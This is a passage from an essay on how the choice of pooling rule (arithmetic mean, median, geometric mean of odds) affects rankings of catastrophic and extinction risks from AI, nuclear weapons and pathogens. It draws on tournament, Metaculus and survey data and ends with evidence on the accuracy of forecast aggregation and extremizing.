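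Suppose that each zero stands for 10⁻¹³ per year, or about one in 130 billion by 2100. At this size odds and probabilities are practically the same, so AI's pooled figure becomes

(5.48 × 10⁻⁵)^(156/163) × (10⁻¹³)^(7/163) ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁵

or 0.0023% per year. The same calculation for nuclear weapons, with 151 non-zero answers and 10 zeros, gives about 3.0 × 10⁻⁶, or 0.0003%. Both figures are less than half of what they were, but AI's lead has grown from about sixfold to nearly eightfold.

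Replacing the zeros with a smaller number would widen the gap between AI and nuclear weapons further. Each tenfold reduction lowers the nuclear figure by a larger factor than the AI figure, because a larger share of the nuclear answers are zeros. The pooled numbers depend on an arbitrary choice of replacement, but no replacement, however small, puts nuclear weapons first. If most of the zeros had been about AI, a small enough replacement would have reversed the ranking.

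The zeros barely change the results of the other two rules. Counting them as ordinary answers lowers the arithmetic mean by 4% for AI and 6% for nuclear weapons, and moves each median a few places down a sorted list of about 160 answers.

Excluding exact zeros also leaves the near-zeros in. Three participants gave nuclear extinction a positive probability of one in a hundred billion or less for the whole period, and they stayed in the pool, where each of them pulls the geometric mean of odds about as hard as a replaced zero would. It is difficult to see why a zero should count for nothing and one in a hundred billion for so much. (Grilo's own estimate for nuclear extinction, about six in a trillion per year, is more than a million times lower than any of the pooled figures, so excluding sceptics wasn't a way of getting the answer he wanted.)

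### Catastrophe, where the order is less secure

For events that kill more than 10% of humans, the risks are much closer together. The superforecasters' medians for 2100 come from Hadshar:

| Superforecasters' median | AI | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | Natural pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 4% | 0.8% | 1% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.01% | 0.0018% |

AI's median for extinction is five times that of nuclear weapons, but for catastrophe nuclear weapons lead by less than a factor of two. The catastrophe gap depends heavily on the date. By 2030, the superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe and AI 0.01%, a fiftyfold difference. The ratio falls to 2.5 by 2050 (1.83% against 0.73%) and to 1.9 by 2100. Reversing the 2030 ranking would take a very large change, while reversing the 2100 ranking might not take much.

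The domain experts' medians are in the opposite order, with 12% for AI and 8% for nuclear weapons. These medians come from separate panels of 30 AI specialists and 13 nuclear specialists. The nuclear specialists do not seem unusual, though. In a post on nuclear risk, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that 45 experts from other fields also had a median of 8% for nuclear catastrophe.

The published XPT results don't show whether the arithmetic mean would put AI catastrophe first among the superforecasters, which would be the most interesting test of the pooling rules on this data. The institute's posts on AI and nuclear risk give medians but not means for the catastrophe questions, and Grilo re-pooled only the extinction questions. Anyone with the individual answers could do the calculation in minutes.

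The evidence is mixed on whether using the arithmetic mean would reverse the order of AI and nuclear catastrophe. With 88 superforecasters, three or four people answering 50% would add about two percentage points to AI's mean, as much as the gap between the two medians. The nuclear answers probably vary less for catastrophe than for extinction. The domain experts' median was twice the superforecasters' for nuclear catastrophe but seven times theirs for nuclear extinction. The institute suggests that the two groups disagreed more about nuclear winter (the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause) than about the chance of a nuclear conflict. On AI, the experts' median was more than five times the superforecasters' even for catastrophe. If the nuclear answers are close together and the AI answers are not, the arithmetic mean has a good chance of reversing the order.

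However, the extinction answers show that a wider spread doesn't raise AI's arithmetic mean when the extra spread comes only from low answers. If the catastrophe answers are distributed the same way, nuclear weapons could stay ahead of AI.

Grilo's average of 0.120% per year gives a lower bound on the mean for AI catastrophe across the whole tournament. It corresponds to an average extinction risk of about 3% to 9% by 2100, depending on how the answers are distributed. Anything that causes extinction within five years also kills more than 10% of humans, so people who answer consistently will give AI catastrophe at least as high a probability as AI extinction (leaving aside very slow extinctions). The mean for AI catastrophe should therefore be at least 3%, and quite possibly much more. But this bound is for superforecasters and experts together, and there is no equally useful limit for nuclear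 catastrophe, so it doesn't settle the order of the two risks.

### Pathogens came from a different survey

The pathogen questions were in surveys outside the main tournament. Bridget Williams, in a post written with the institute, says participants gave no written reasons for their answers and had no round of discussion. The published numbers are from the second of two surveys, which 73 superforecasters and only seven biological risk experts completed. Fourteen biological risk experts had completed the first.

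The people who answer a follow-up survey can have quite a different median from the full group, even when the forecasts and the pooling rule stay the same. Hadshar gives an example. The median superforecaster put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered the survey's questions about advanced AI, the median of the forecasts they had made in the tournament was 0.225%, two-fifths lower, although only about ten people had dropped out.

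For extinction, this makes no difference to the ranking. Even at 0.225%, AI is far above the 0.012% for both kinds of pathogen added together. For catastrophe, the pathogen figures add up to 1.8%, against 2.13% for AI. If AI's median for catastrophe also fell in the follow-up group, a drop of only 16% would put AI behind pathogens and into third place. (As a sum of two medians, the 1.8% is itself only approximate.)

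Williams reports that every group in the tournament, including the domain experts, considered biological risk the least likely of the three to cause extinction. This seems inconsistent with the figures in the two posts. The seven biological risk experts had a combined median of 1.01% for extinction by pathogens, nearly double the 0.55% that the 13 nuclear experts gave for extinction by nuclear weapons. The comparison may have used a different set of experts or answers. A median of seven people is also weak evidence.

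The superforecasters' views about spending also suggest that AI and nuclear weapons were close. The institute asked how participants would divide $50 billion if nobody were already spending money to prevent catastrophes, and in the final survey superforecasters gave the largest share to nuclear weapons and the second largest to AI. Although nuclear weapons ranked above AI in their forecasts of catastrophe, they put AI first when asked where to put an extra $10,000 or 100 extra researchers. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI was underfunded, given what others were already spending.

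These answers all date from 2022, so they are more useful for studying pooling rules than for learning what well-informed forecasters think about AI now.

### Metaculus

Metaculus is a public forecasting website where people can keep updating their forecasts, so it offers more recent numbers. Tamay, in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, summarised a series of questions that he had written for the site. An early version of the post, based on nearly 2,000 predictions, gave these risks by 2100:

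| Cause | Catastrophe | Near-extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4.18% | 0.29% |
| Biotechnology | 4.18% | 0.17% |
| AI | 3.99% | 1.88% |

Near-extinction here means a catastrophe that also reduces the population by at least 95% within 25 years.

The three risks are practically tied for catastrophe, with less than 0.2 percentage points between first and last, but for near-extinction the forecast for AI is more than six times the next highest. Metaculus produced these figures by giving more weight to forecasters with better track records, so they don't follow any of the three rules. Almost any change to the weights could have reordered the catastrophe column, so AI's third place there is not meaningful.

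The underlying questions allow a more direct comparison. Each question in Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* asks whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to a particular cause. In snapshots from around the end of 2024, the site showed both the median and the mean for AI, for Metaculus' question on nuclear war and for Tamay's question on biotechnology:

| Share of catastrophe risk | Forecasters | Median | Arithmetic mean |
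|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 368 | 35.0% | 40.2% |
| Nuclear war | 244 | 26.0% | 30.3% |
| Biotechnology | 219 | 27.0% | 29.4% |

AI ranks first by both the median and the mean. Biotechnology is slightly ahead of nuclear war by the median and slightly behind it by the mean. Multiplying all three shares by the chance of any catastrophe would give the probability of each one without changing the order.

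The differences for second place are about one percentage point, so they matter little. Over a hundred more people answered the question about AI than either of the others, so the groups also differ. The three means add up to 99.9%, which leaves almost nothing for climate change, nanotechnology or anything else. A single group could not have produced these means if each person's answers had added up to 100%.

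The later snapshots show more of the spread. Metaculus had community forecasts of 30% for AI (with a range of 10% to 66.6%), 23% for biotechnology (15% to 35%) and 22% for nuclear war (12% to 38%). AI has the lowest bottom end and by far the highest top end, a pattern that can produce reversals but probably doesn't here. The midpoint of each range in log odds is about 32% for AI, 24% for biotechnology and 22% for nuclear war, so the geometric mean of odds would most likely rank AI first too.

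In August 2025, the forecast for any catastrophe by 2100 in Tamay's *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* was 35%. Multiplying this by the forecast probability of each cause, given a catastrophe, gives about 10.5% for AI, 8% for biotechnology and 7.7% for nuclear war. The early post had 3.99% for AI and 4.18% for each of the other two. Part of AI's rise from last to first may be real, but the early figures were weighted by track record and the later ones are ordinary community forecasts, so the comparison mixes two pooling rules.

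AI's lead is much larger for near-extinction. Tamay's question was whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the population by 95% or more. In October 2024 the median forecast was 68% and the mean was 60%. (When the median is above 50%, spread pulls the mean down instead of up.) A different Metaculus snapshot had 45%. The corresponding forecasts were 5% for a nuclear catastrophe and 7% for a biological one. Even with the 45% figure, multiplying AI's share of catastrophes by its chance of near-extinction gives 13.5%, compared with 1.6% for biotechnology and 1.1% for nuclear war. No plausible change of pooling rule would overturn this eightfold lead.

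The two AI snapshots also show how unstable a median can be. The median was 68% with 226 forecasters and 45% with 241. Fifteen extra people can't move a median that far if most of the answers are near the middle. Some of the others may have revised their forecasts, but the range given with the 45% median was 13% to 86%, so there were probably few answers near the middle.

### A small panel where the order changes

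For a ranking that does depend on the rule, we can look at a much smaller group. Samotsvety (2024) asked seven forecasters how likely various dangers were to kill more than a million people directly in any one year of the next ten. This is a far lower bar than 10% of humanity. The post lists the individual answers, and pooling them by each rule gives:

| | War | Natural pandemic | Third world war | AI |
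|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 25.3% | 23.1% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Median | 21.5% | 24.5% | 11% | 13% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 25% | 22% | 15% | 9.7% |

AI is a bigger risk than a third world war by the median, a clearly smaller one by the geometric mean of odds, and a slightly smaller one by the arithmetic mean. Natural pandemics rank above war by the median but below it by the other two methods.

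The answers on AI were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. Those on a third world war were 10%, 10%, 12% and 40%. The geometric mean of odds gives a lot of weight to the 1% and the 2%, and no answer on world war was below 10%. The median does not depend on how far the 40% on world war is from the other three answers. World war leads on the arithmetic mean only because of that 40%, and AI would have come first if that forecaster had answered 35%.

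Samotsvety used the geometric mean of odds, so its published ranking puts world war above AI. The median of the same answers reverses that order. Six people answered on AI and only four on world war, so part of the difference comes from who answered. The categories also overlap. A biological weapon that an AI invents and a state uses in a third world war would count under AI, biological weapons and world war. The summary at the top of the post gives 12% for world war, not 15%, so the listed answers may not be the final set.

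Three forecasters put the risk from engineered biological weapons at 2%, 2% and 2.5%. The median is 2% and the other two rules give about 2.2%, so the estimate is far below the one for AI under all three rules. The order changes only between risks whose estimates were already close.

### Tables that mix rules

The comparisons so far have applied, or tried to apply, the same rule to every risk, but published estimates use different rules. The XPT's headline figures are medians, Rodriguez's nuclear figures are arithmetic means, Samotsvety's are mostly geometric means of odds, and Tamay's early ones are weighted by track record. Someone who takes each risk's estimate from a different source can therefore end up with a ranking that no single rule would produce.

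In Grilo's figures, AI ranks above nuclear weapons under every rule, but comparing estimates pooled by different rules can reverse that order. Nuclear weapons' arithmetic mean (0.0208% per year) is higher than AI's median (0.0129%). Similarly, the arithmetic mean for natural hazards (0.0084%) is higher than AI's geometric mean of odds (0.0055%), so comparing those two would put asteroids and volcanoes above AI. About 70% of the natural hazards figure comes from a single answer of 50% by 2100.

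On the Metaculus question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, the median of 44 forecasters was 1% and the mean was 19.1%. A mean that high requires the upper half of the group to have averaged at least 37%. Compared with the XPT nuclear experts' median of 0.55%, AI looks about twice as dangerous as nuclear weapons if the Metaculus median is used, and about 35 times as dangerous if the mean is used.

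Hadshar's comparison of AI estimates puts several kinds of number in one row: the superforecasters' median of 2.13% for catastrophe by 2100, 3.99% from Metaculus, 5% from a 2008 survey, and about 14% from one researcher's chain of estimated steps. The footnotes warn that definitions and dates differ, and the row is a fair picture of how much estimates of AI risk vary. However, comparing a single figure from the row with an estimate for another risk can be misleading. Metaculus' 3.99% for AI is nearly the same as the XPT's 4% for nuclear weapons, but within the XPT the nuclear estimate is almost twice the AI estimate.

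The largest collection of this kind is a database by Aird (2020), which lists survey medians alongside estimates by single authors. For the chance that no humans are alive in 2100, it includes both a median of 1% and a mean of 8% from Metaculus in July 2019, and Aird uses the median in the database's calculations. It also contains one fairly clean set of comparisons, from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. The participants' median estimates for extinction by 2100 were 5% for superintelligent AI, 5% for molecular nanotechnology weapons, 2% for the biggest engineered pandemic and 1% for nuclear wars. The estimate for AI was five times that for nuclear war, as it was among the XPT's superforecasters, but the 2008 group ranked engineered pandemics above nuclear war and the superforecasters ranked them below it. The conference report plotted the individual responses, so someone could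 re-pool those too.

*Aggregating & inferring from x-risk estimates*, a set of slides on such collections, lists common mistakes, including combining estimates of quite different things and using only arithmetic means. It also suggests showing several averages for each risk, along with a measure of spread. Readers could then easily spot most tables that mix statistics by checking whether each column uses the same one throughout.

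Aird's database averages eight estimates of total risk, after converting each to a figure per century. The mean is 18.2% and the median 17.6%, so choosing between them hardly changes the result. But the eight include estimates of human extinction, of a permanent loss of humanity's potential, and of the end of present-day civilisation, so it is hard to say what event the 18% describes.

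## AI estimates built by pooling models and scenarios

A single-author estimate in a database like Aird's may itself be pooled. Analysts often combine many parameter values, scenarios or historical analogies into one figure, as Rodriguez did with four estimates of nuclear war. The formulas are the same as for a panel, but the inputs are parts of one analysis, and the analyst decides how many there are and where to divide them. The resulting AI figure often appears beside a nuclear or biological figure made in a completely different way.

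### Six stages and 5,000 random chains

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a 2022 essay by Bates, estimates the probability that an out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) permanently disempowers humanity, assuming that someone builds AGI. The essay was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker. The fund's own estimate was 15%, and it had given 3% as an example of a figure low enough to change its direction.

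The essay uses an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which catastrophe requires every one of a series of stages to happen. Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for the probability of each stage, given the earlier ones. Fourteen of them described themselves as experts. Bates changed answers of 0% to 1% and answers of 100% to 99%, because certainty has infinite log odds, and then pooled each stage:

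| Stage | Pooled answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% |
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI that still looks attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AGI gets inputs that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity for good | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
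| All six multiplied together | 18.7% |

Bates argues that 18.7% is far too high because it ignores how uncertain each stage is. To include that uncertainty, the essay uses a method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no aliens. For each of the six stages, a computer makes a separate random pick from the respondents' answers. It then multiplies the six picks to get one possible risk. It repeats this 5,000 times, and the geometric mean of odds across the results is about 1.6%, the essay's headline figure.

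The arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 results is 9.65%. The median is just under 3%, since about 51% of the results are below 3%. So the choice of pooling rule determines whether the essay's figure is above or below the fund's 3%.

A low answer has a large effect in a chain because later answers cannot raise the product. Six answers of 60% multiply to about 5%. If the fifth answer is 10% instead, the product is only 1.3% even when the sixth is 100%. Many chains therefore have a very low product, which pulls down the geometric mean of odds.

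But uncertainty alone doesn't lower the arithmetic mean. When the picks are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages. In a discussion with readers, Bates multiplied the arithmetic means of the six stages and got 9.74%, almost the same as the 9.65% from the random chains. (The survey had some missing answers, which probably explains most of the difference.)

The 18.7% is higher than either because it uses the geometric mean of odds at each stage. Most stage answers are above 50%, where this mean is usually higher than the arithmetic mean. For answers of 50%, 99% and 99.99%, the arithmetic mean is 83% and the geometric mean of odds is 99%. Multiplying the stages together gives probabilities that are mostly far below 50%, where the geometric mean of odds is lower than the arithmetic mean. Using it therefore raises the estimate if the analyst pools before multiplying,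 and lowers it if the analyst multiplies first. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes largely from this change of order, and Bates acknowledged that switching methods partway was slightly improper.

The estimate also depends on whether people are asked about the conditions for catastrophe or the conditions for survival. If the 42 people had given the same answers about six things that all have to go right for humanity to survive, the same procedure would have put the chance of survival at 1.6% and the risk at 98.4%. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) discusses a different layered model of AI risk and argues that someone with no view either way should put the probability of doom higher than it first appears, because of how the layers relate to each other.

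### Should a bettor use 1.6%?

The main objection from readers was about betting. If each random chain describes a world we might be living in, the overall probability of catastrophe is

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(world) × P(catastrophe in that world)

This is the arithmetic mean. Around 5% of the chains give a risk of 50% or more, and those alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to it. Anyone who accepts the chains as a list of possible worlds must therefore accept a risk above 1.6%.

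One reader illustrated this with two coins. The first is fair. The second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and both versions are equally likely. You win if both coins land heads, so your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. A button pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose. The arithmetic mean is 25%, so pressing the button gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds is only 9%, which implies an average loss of $11, so someone who relied on it would turn down a good bet.

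Bates replied that both averages are misleading and that the whole distribution matters more. Suppose you buy a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then tells you that the risk is 50% if a certain bad electrician did the wiring and 1% if not. You would want to find out who did it, because the two cases call for different precautions. This is a good argument for publishing the distribution, and for research into whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world.

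It doesn't support the 1.6%, though. The risk averages 10% only if there is about an 18% chance that the bad electrician did the wiring. With those weights, the geometric mean of odds gives 2.3%. About a hundred of a thousand houses like this one would burn in a year, so an insurer who set premiums for 23 fires would not collect enough to cover the claims.

The paper about alien civilisations doesn't help much here. Ted Sanders, commenting under Schukraft (2023), *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, pointed out that the expected number of civilisations is a different quantity from the probability that there are any, so it can be high even if there are probably none. For catastrophe, the probability is already the quantity we want, so there is no similar paradox to resolve. Sanders later softened his criticism after noticing that the essay pools survey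 answers and doesn't simply split up one probability.

If an analyst does split up one probability, the geometric mean of odds depends on where the splits are. Here is one risk of 10%, divided into worlds in three ways:

| Possible worlds | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Half at 9.9%, half at 10.1% | 10% | 10% |
| Half at 1%, half at 19% | 10% | 4.6% |
| Nine-tenths at 0.1%, one-tenth at 99.1% | 10% | 0.3% |

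The three rows could all describe the same beliefs about the same event. An analyst who uses the geometric mean of odds over scenarios can lower the estimated risk thirtyfold by describing the scenarios in more detail.

The 1.6% is easier to defend if each chain represents a forecaster's view rather than a possible world. Bates said there was no firm principle for choosing between the two averages here, and had only a weak preference for the geometric mean of odds. Jaime Sevilla, another commenter under Schukraft's announcement, didn't think using the geometric mean was a major fault, mainly because it had been accurate on other questions. Zach Stein-Perlman disagreed and thought the headline figure should have been 9.7%.

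### Mixing different people's answers

Sevilla mainly objected that the method treats the stages as independent. Most of the 5,000 chains combine answers from several people, so they represent views that nobody in the survey held. Someone who expects AI to be easy to control will probably give low answers at several stages, and picking answers at random removes this correlation.

Suppose one person gives 10% at each of six stages and another gives 99% at each. Multiplying the stages gives totals of one in a million and 94%. The arithmetic mean of these totals is 47%, and the geometric mean of odds is 0.4%. If a computer mixes the two people's answers stage by stage, the arithmetic mean falls to 2.6% and the geometric mean of odds to 0.1%, because 63 of the 64 possible chains contain at least one 10%.

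Bates gave readers the same comparison for the real survey:

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed at random | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Each person's own answers multiplied | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Sevilla thought the essay should have pooled each person's own total with the geometric mean of odds, which gives the 2.3%. The essay lists this problem among its weaknesses. Bates calls the essay's method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters" and gives the example that if the first AGI is a copy of a human brain, it may also be easier to make safe.

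In the discussion, Bates defended the assumption on the grounds that the correlations were fairly small and might lower the result by about half, which is tolerable when the estimates are uncertain by a factor of ten. But the low answers look clustered. Ten of the 42 people gave at least one answer below 10%, and three of them gave three or more. If the low answers had been scattered at random, we would expect fewer than one person to have that many. It's less clear whether the clustering should be kept, because it may reflect how the stages depend on each other or only that some people are optimistic about everything.

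A few low answers also have a large effect on the estimate. Leaving out the most extreme tenth of the answers at each stage, as a reader suggested, raised the geometric mean of odds to about 7%. Bates mentioned removing the lowest tenth but didn't say whether the highest tenth was removed too. Either way, dropping a few answers per stage had a bigger effect than keeping each person's answers together.

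All of these AI figures are far above the roughly 0.1% that the median XPT participant gave for extinction by nuclear war. With or without mixing, the arithmetic mean for AI is above the superforecasters' 4% for a nuclear catastrophe, and the geometric mean of odds is below it. But this isn't a proper reversal of the ranking, because the AI figures are for permanent disempowerment and assume that AGI exists, while the nuclear figure is for the death of 10% of humanity.

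### Reference classes

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, an essay by Freitas-Groff, pools historical analogies instead of survey answers. It looks for groups of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble, such as the spread of humans among other animals, and uses their outcomes as a starting point for a forecast. The essay won second prize in the 2023 Open Philanthropy contest, though the judges said they did not agree with every argument in the winning entries.

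The essay contains one of the largest gaps between pooling rules in any work on AI risk. For one quantity over fifty years, the weighted arithmetic mean is 5.99%, about 425 times the weighted geometric mean of 0.0141%. If both were probabilities of extinction, AI would rank far above nuclear war (0.1%) under the arithmetic mean and well below it under the geometric mean.

However, they aren't probabilities of extinction. They are estimates of the share of existing species' resources that a newly superintelligent species takes over. The inputs include the share of land that humans use and the share of animal biomass made up of humans and their livestock. A share of land can't be compared with a probability of nuclear extinction at all. The essay's extinction figures are in separate rows:

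| Figure | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources taken by a superintelligent species, 50 years | 5.99% | 0.0141% | 425 |
| Extinction, based on superintelligent species, 50 years | 6.69% | 0.524% | 13 |
| Extinction, based on earlier technologies, 50 years | 3.94% | 2.78% | 1.4 |
| Extinction, based on known extinction threats, 50 years | 0.00539% | 0.000365% | 15 |
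| Extinction, all classes, 50 years | 3.75% | 0.0322% | 116 |
| Extinction, all classes, no time limit | 4.98% | 0.131% | 38 |

For the class based on superintelligent species, both extinction figures are above 0.1%, so AI ranks above nuclear war under either pooling rule. For all classes together over fifty years, 0.1% falls between the two figures, so the ranking appears to reverse between the two rules.

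This reversal remains when both risks are pooled with the same rule. Grilo's pooled nuclear answers correspond to at most 1.6% by 2100 with the arithmetic mean and about 0.07% with the geometric mean of odds. The AI estimate is at least twice the nuclear estimate with the arithmetic mean, but about half of it with the geometric mean of odds. Without the fifty-year limit, AI ranks first under both rules, so even this reversal depends on the time period.

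The spread in these figures also comes partly from the analyst's choices. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff uses this 50% as one estimate and divides it by eight to get another, 6.25%, because there are eight species of great ape and only humans seem to have caused extinctions. Dividing the 50% by the 450 species of primate instead gives a third estimate, 0.11%.

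With equal weights, the arithmetic mean of those three is 18.8% and the geometric mean of odds is 4.0%. Leaving out the primate version raises the arithmetic mean by half, to 28.1%, and the geometric mean fivefold, to 20.5%. The essay gives less weight to estimates that largely repeat each other, which helps, but choosing the weights also takes judgement. A very low number in a panel at least reflects somebody's belief that the risk is very low, whereas here it may only reflect the analyst's decision to try a larger denominator.

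Some of the arithmetic also looks wrong. For the chance that an AI system like today's kills eight billion people, the geometric mean is 0.139%, but the highest estimate is 0.104%. An average can't exceed its highest input if the weights add up to one. Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and a place to start, so it would be unwise to rank AI below nuclear war because of a twofold difference in one of its rows.

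### Before comparing such a figure with another risk's

Analysts don't have to reduce their uncertainty to a single probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends additional tools for situations where there is little evidence to base one on. But rankings still mostly use single probabilities, and before putting a pooled AI figure into one, it's worth checking a few things:

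- What has to happen? Losing control of the future, going extinct and losing a share of the world's resources are different outcomes, and the first doesn't require anyone to die.
- Does the figure assume that advanced AI exists? Both essays do. If there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives in the period, a 10% risk given AGI adds only five percentage points to the overall risk.
- What is the deadline? Bates's survey has none, while most nuclear forecasts stop at a fixed year.
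- What did the analyst pool, and at which step? The 18.7% and the 1.6% both use the geometric mean of odds on the same survey.
- Would the figure change much if the analyst merged two stages, dropped an analogy or split a scenario in half? If so, a small lead over another risk means very little.
- Did the other risk get the same treatment? Extinction by nuclear war also needs a chain of events, from the first launch to the death of the last survivors. Mixing people's answers along that chain could shrink the nuclear figure too.

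## Accuracy of the rules on questions that have resolved

Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked yet, but researchers can pool old forecasts on shorter-range questions that have resolved and see which rule came closest to what happened. In the two largest tests with human forecasters, the geometric mean of odds was slightly more accurate than the median and the arithmetic mean. In some tests with language models, the arithmetic mean has done better. Almost all of this evidence is about events with a chance of at least 1%, but the rules differ most below that.

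### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave the actual outcome. A forecast of 80% scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't. Lower scores are again better. Always answering 50% scores 0.69.

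Both scores are "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best score on average by stating what they really believe. The Brier score corresponds mathematically to pooling by the arithmetic mean, and the log score to pooling by the geometric mean of odds. The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. If an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.01% have almost the same Brier score (0.98 and 0.9998), but their log scores are 4.6 and 9.2. A forecast of zero would have an infinite log score.

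### Tests with human forecasters

Much of the case for the geometric mean of odds comes from *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014), which used forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. The paper's formula raises the geometric mean of odds to a power, which moves the result away from 50%. This formula beat several widely used rules. According to Jaime Sevilla, who has written several forum posts on pooling, the plain geometric mean of odds also had a better Brier score than the arithmetic mean and the median, although some more complicated formulas beat it.

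Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who co-wrote the paper, ran the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for a US government forecasting tournament. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* explains that the organisers picked questions whose reasonable answers would be between 10% and 90%. If the 69 questions were like that, the rules' results could differ only slightly. Sevilla simulated panels of ten people and found that the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds were typically within three percentage points of each other when forecasts were between 10% and 90%. When forecasts were between 0.7% and 99.2%, the gap could reach 18 points.

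A forum user called Simon_M ran a similar test on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The typical question had 78 forecasters. Simon_M pooled the forecasts twice, once counting everyone equally and once giving more weight to recent forecasts, as Metaculus does:

| | Log score, weighted | Log score, unweighted | Brier score, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.370 | 0.409 | 0.116 |
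| Median | 0.380 | 0.417 | 0.121 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.392 | 0.438 | 0.122 |

The geometric mean of odds has the best score in every column, but only by a small margin. A log score of 0.370 is equivalent to giving the actual outcome a probability of 69.1% every time, and 0.392 is equivalent to 67.6%. Weighting matters more than the choice of rule, since the worst rule with weights scores better than the best rule without them.

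The best simple rule in the test was the geometric mean of the raw probabilities (the version in which "yes" and "no" don't add up to 100%), with a weighted log score of 0.368. Simon_M included it because it gives lower numbers and Metaculus users tended to overestimate the chance that things would happen. In a slightly larger set of Metaculus questions that Sevilla studied, only 36% resolved "yes", so a formula can score well partly by giving low numbers. This may also explain some of the lead that the geometric mean of odds has over the arithmetic mean, since the geometric mean of odds is the lower of the two when most forecasts are below 50%.

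Older results are less favourable to the geometric mean. Seaver (1978), in *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals*, asked ten groups of four people, mostly graduate students, 100 two-answer general knowledge questions. Participants picked the likelier answer and gave it a probability between 50% and 100%. When the results are converted to Brier scores, where lower is better, the arithmetic mean scored 0.219 and the geometric mean 0.215 before the groups interacted, and 0.212 and 0.222 afterwards. Seaver found no significant overall difference between the two rules.

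Seaver also found that interaction made the groups' probabilities more extreme but less well calibrated, meaning that they were further from how often the events actually happened. The XPT's participants argued with each other for months, and once people have shared their evidence, a rule that gives more extreme answers is more likely to be overconfident.

The blog post *How and When to Listen to the Crowd* reports that the arithmetic mean was clearly more accurate than the geometric mean of the probabilities, however many forecasts were combined. It was also more accurate than every "power mean" of the odds, a family of averages that has the geometric mean of odds as a limiting case. Overall, the evidence from human forecasters still favours the geometric mean of odds, but the advantage is small and some datasets don't show it.

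### Extremizing

People extremize a pooled forecast, or raise its odds to a power above 1, because a group together often has more evidence than any one member.

Suppose two people start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that is four times as likely if the event will happen. Each now gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. All three rules pool these forecasts to 80%, but someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. Squaring the pooled odds gives this result. But if both people had found the same piece of evidence, 80% would already be correct, and squaring would make the forecast overconfident. The right power to raise the pooled odds to therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, by Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, proposes a model of this overlap.

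It is unclear whether anyone can know the right power in advance. Satopää and colleagues fitted theirs to the data. Sevilla's early post *Aggregating forecasts* gives the range for their best value as 1.161 to 3.921, and notes that their assumptions about how forecasts are distributed did not hold for the real forecasts. This range is very wide for rare events, since a pooled forecast of 5% becomes 3.2% with the lowest power and 0.001% with the highest.

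Simon_M tried a power of 2.5 on the Metaculus questions. The Brier score improved slightly, from 0.116 to 0.115, but the log score got worse, from 0.370 to 0.386. A few confident mistakes could produce this pattern. A power of 2.5 turns a pooled forecast of 5% into 0.06%. If the event happens, this raises the log score from 3.0 to 7.4 but the Brier score only from 0.90 to 1.00. Simon_M also thought that Metaculus users had been underconfident in earlier years and had since improved. If so, a power fitted to old questions would be too high for new ones.

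Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden found a way to choose the power without fitting it to past results. They treat pooling as a game against an adversary. You choose a formula, and the adversary then chooses what each expert knows and how it relates to the truth, so as to make your formula do as badly as possible compared with someone who has all the experts' information. The adversary has to respect one condition: roughly, each extra expert adds less than the one before. For n experts, the extremizing factor that does best in the worst case is

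d = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2) / (n² − n − 1)

The extremizing factor is 1 for a single expert, 1.29 for two and 1.62 for ten, and it approaches √3 (about 1.73) as the panel grows.

Sevilla tested this factor on 899 Metaculus questions, again giving more weight to recent forecasts:

| Pooled forecast | Log score |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.392 |
| Arithmetic mean, extremized with a power of 1.60 | 0.355 |
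| Geometric mean of odds | 0.370 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized with a power of 1.55 | 0.350 |
| Geometric mean of odds, Neyman and Roughgarden's factor | 0.351 |
| The same, but moving away from 36% instead of 50% | 0.340 |

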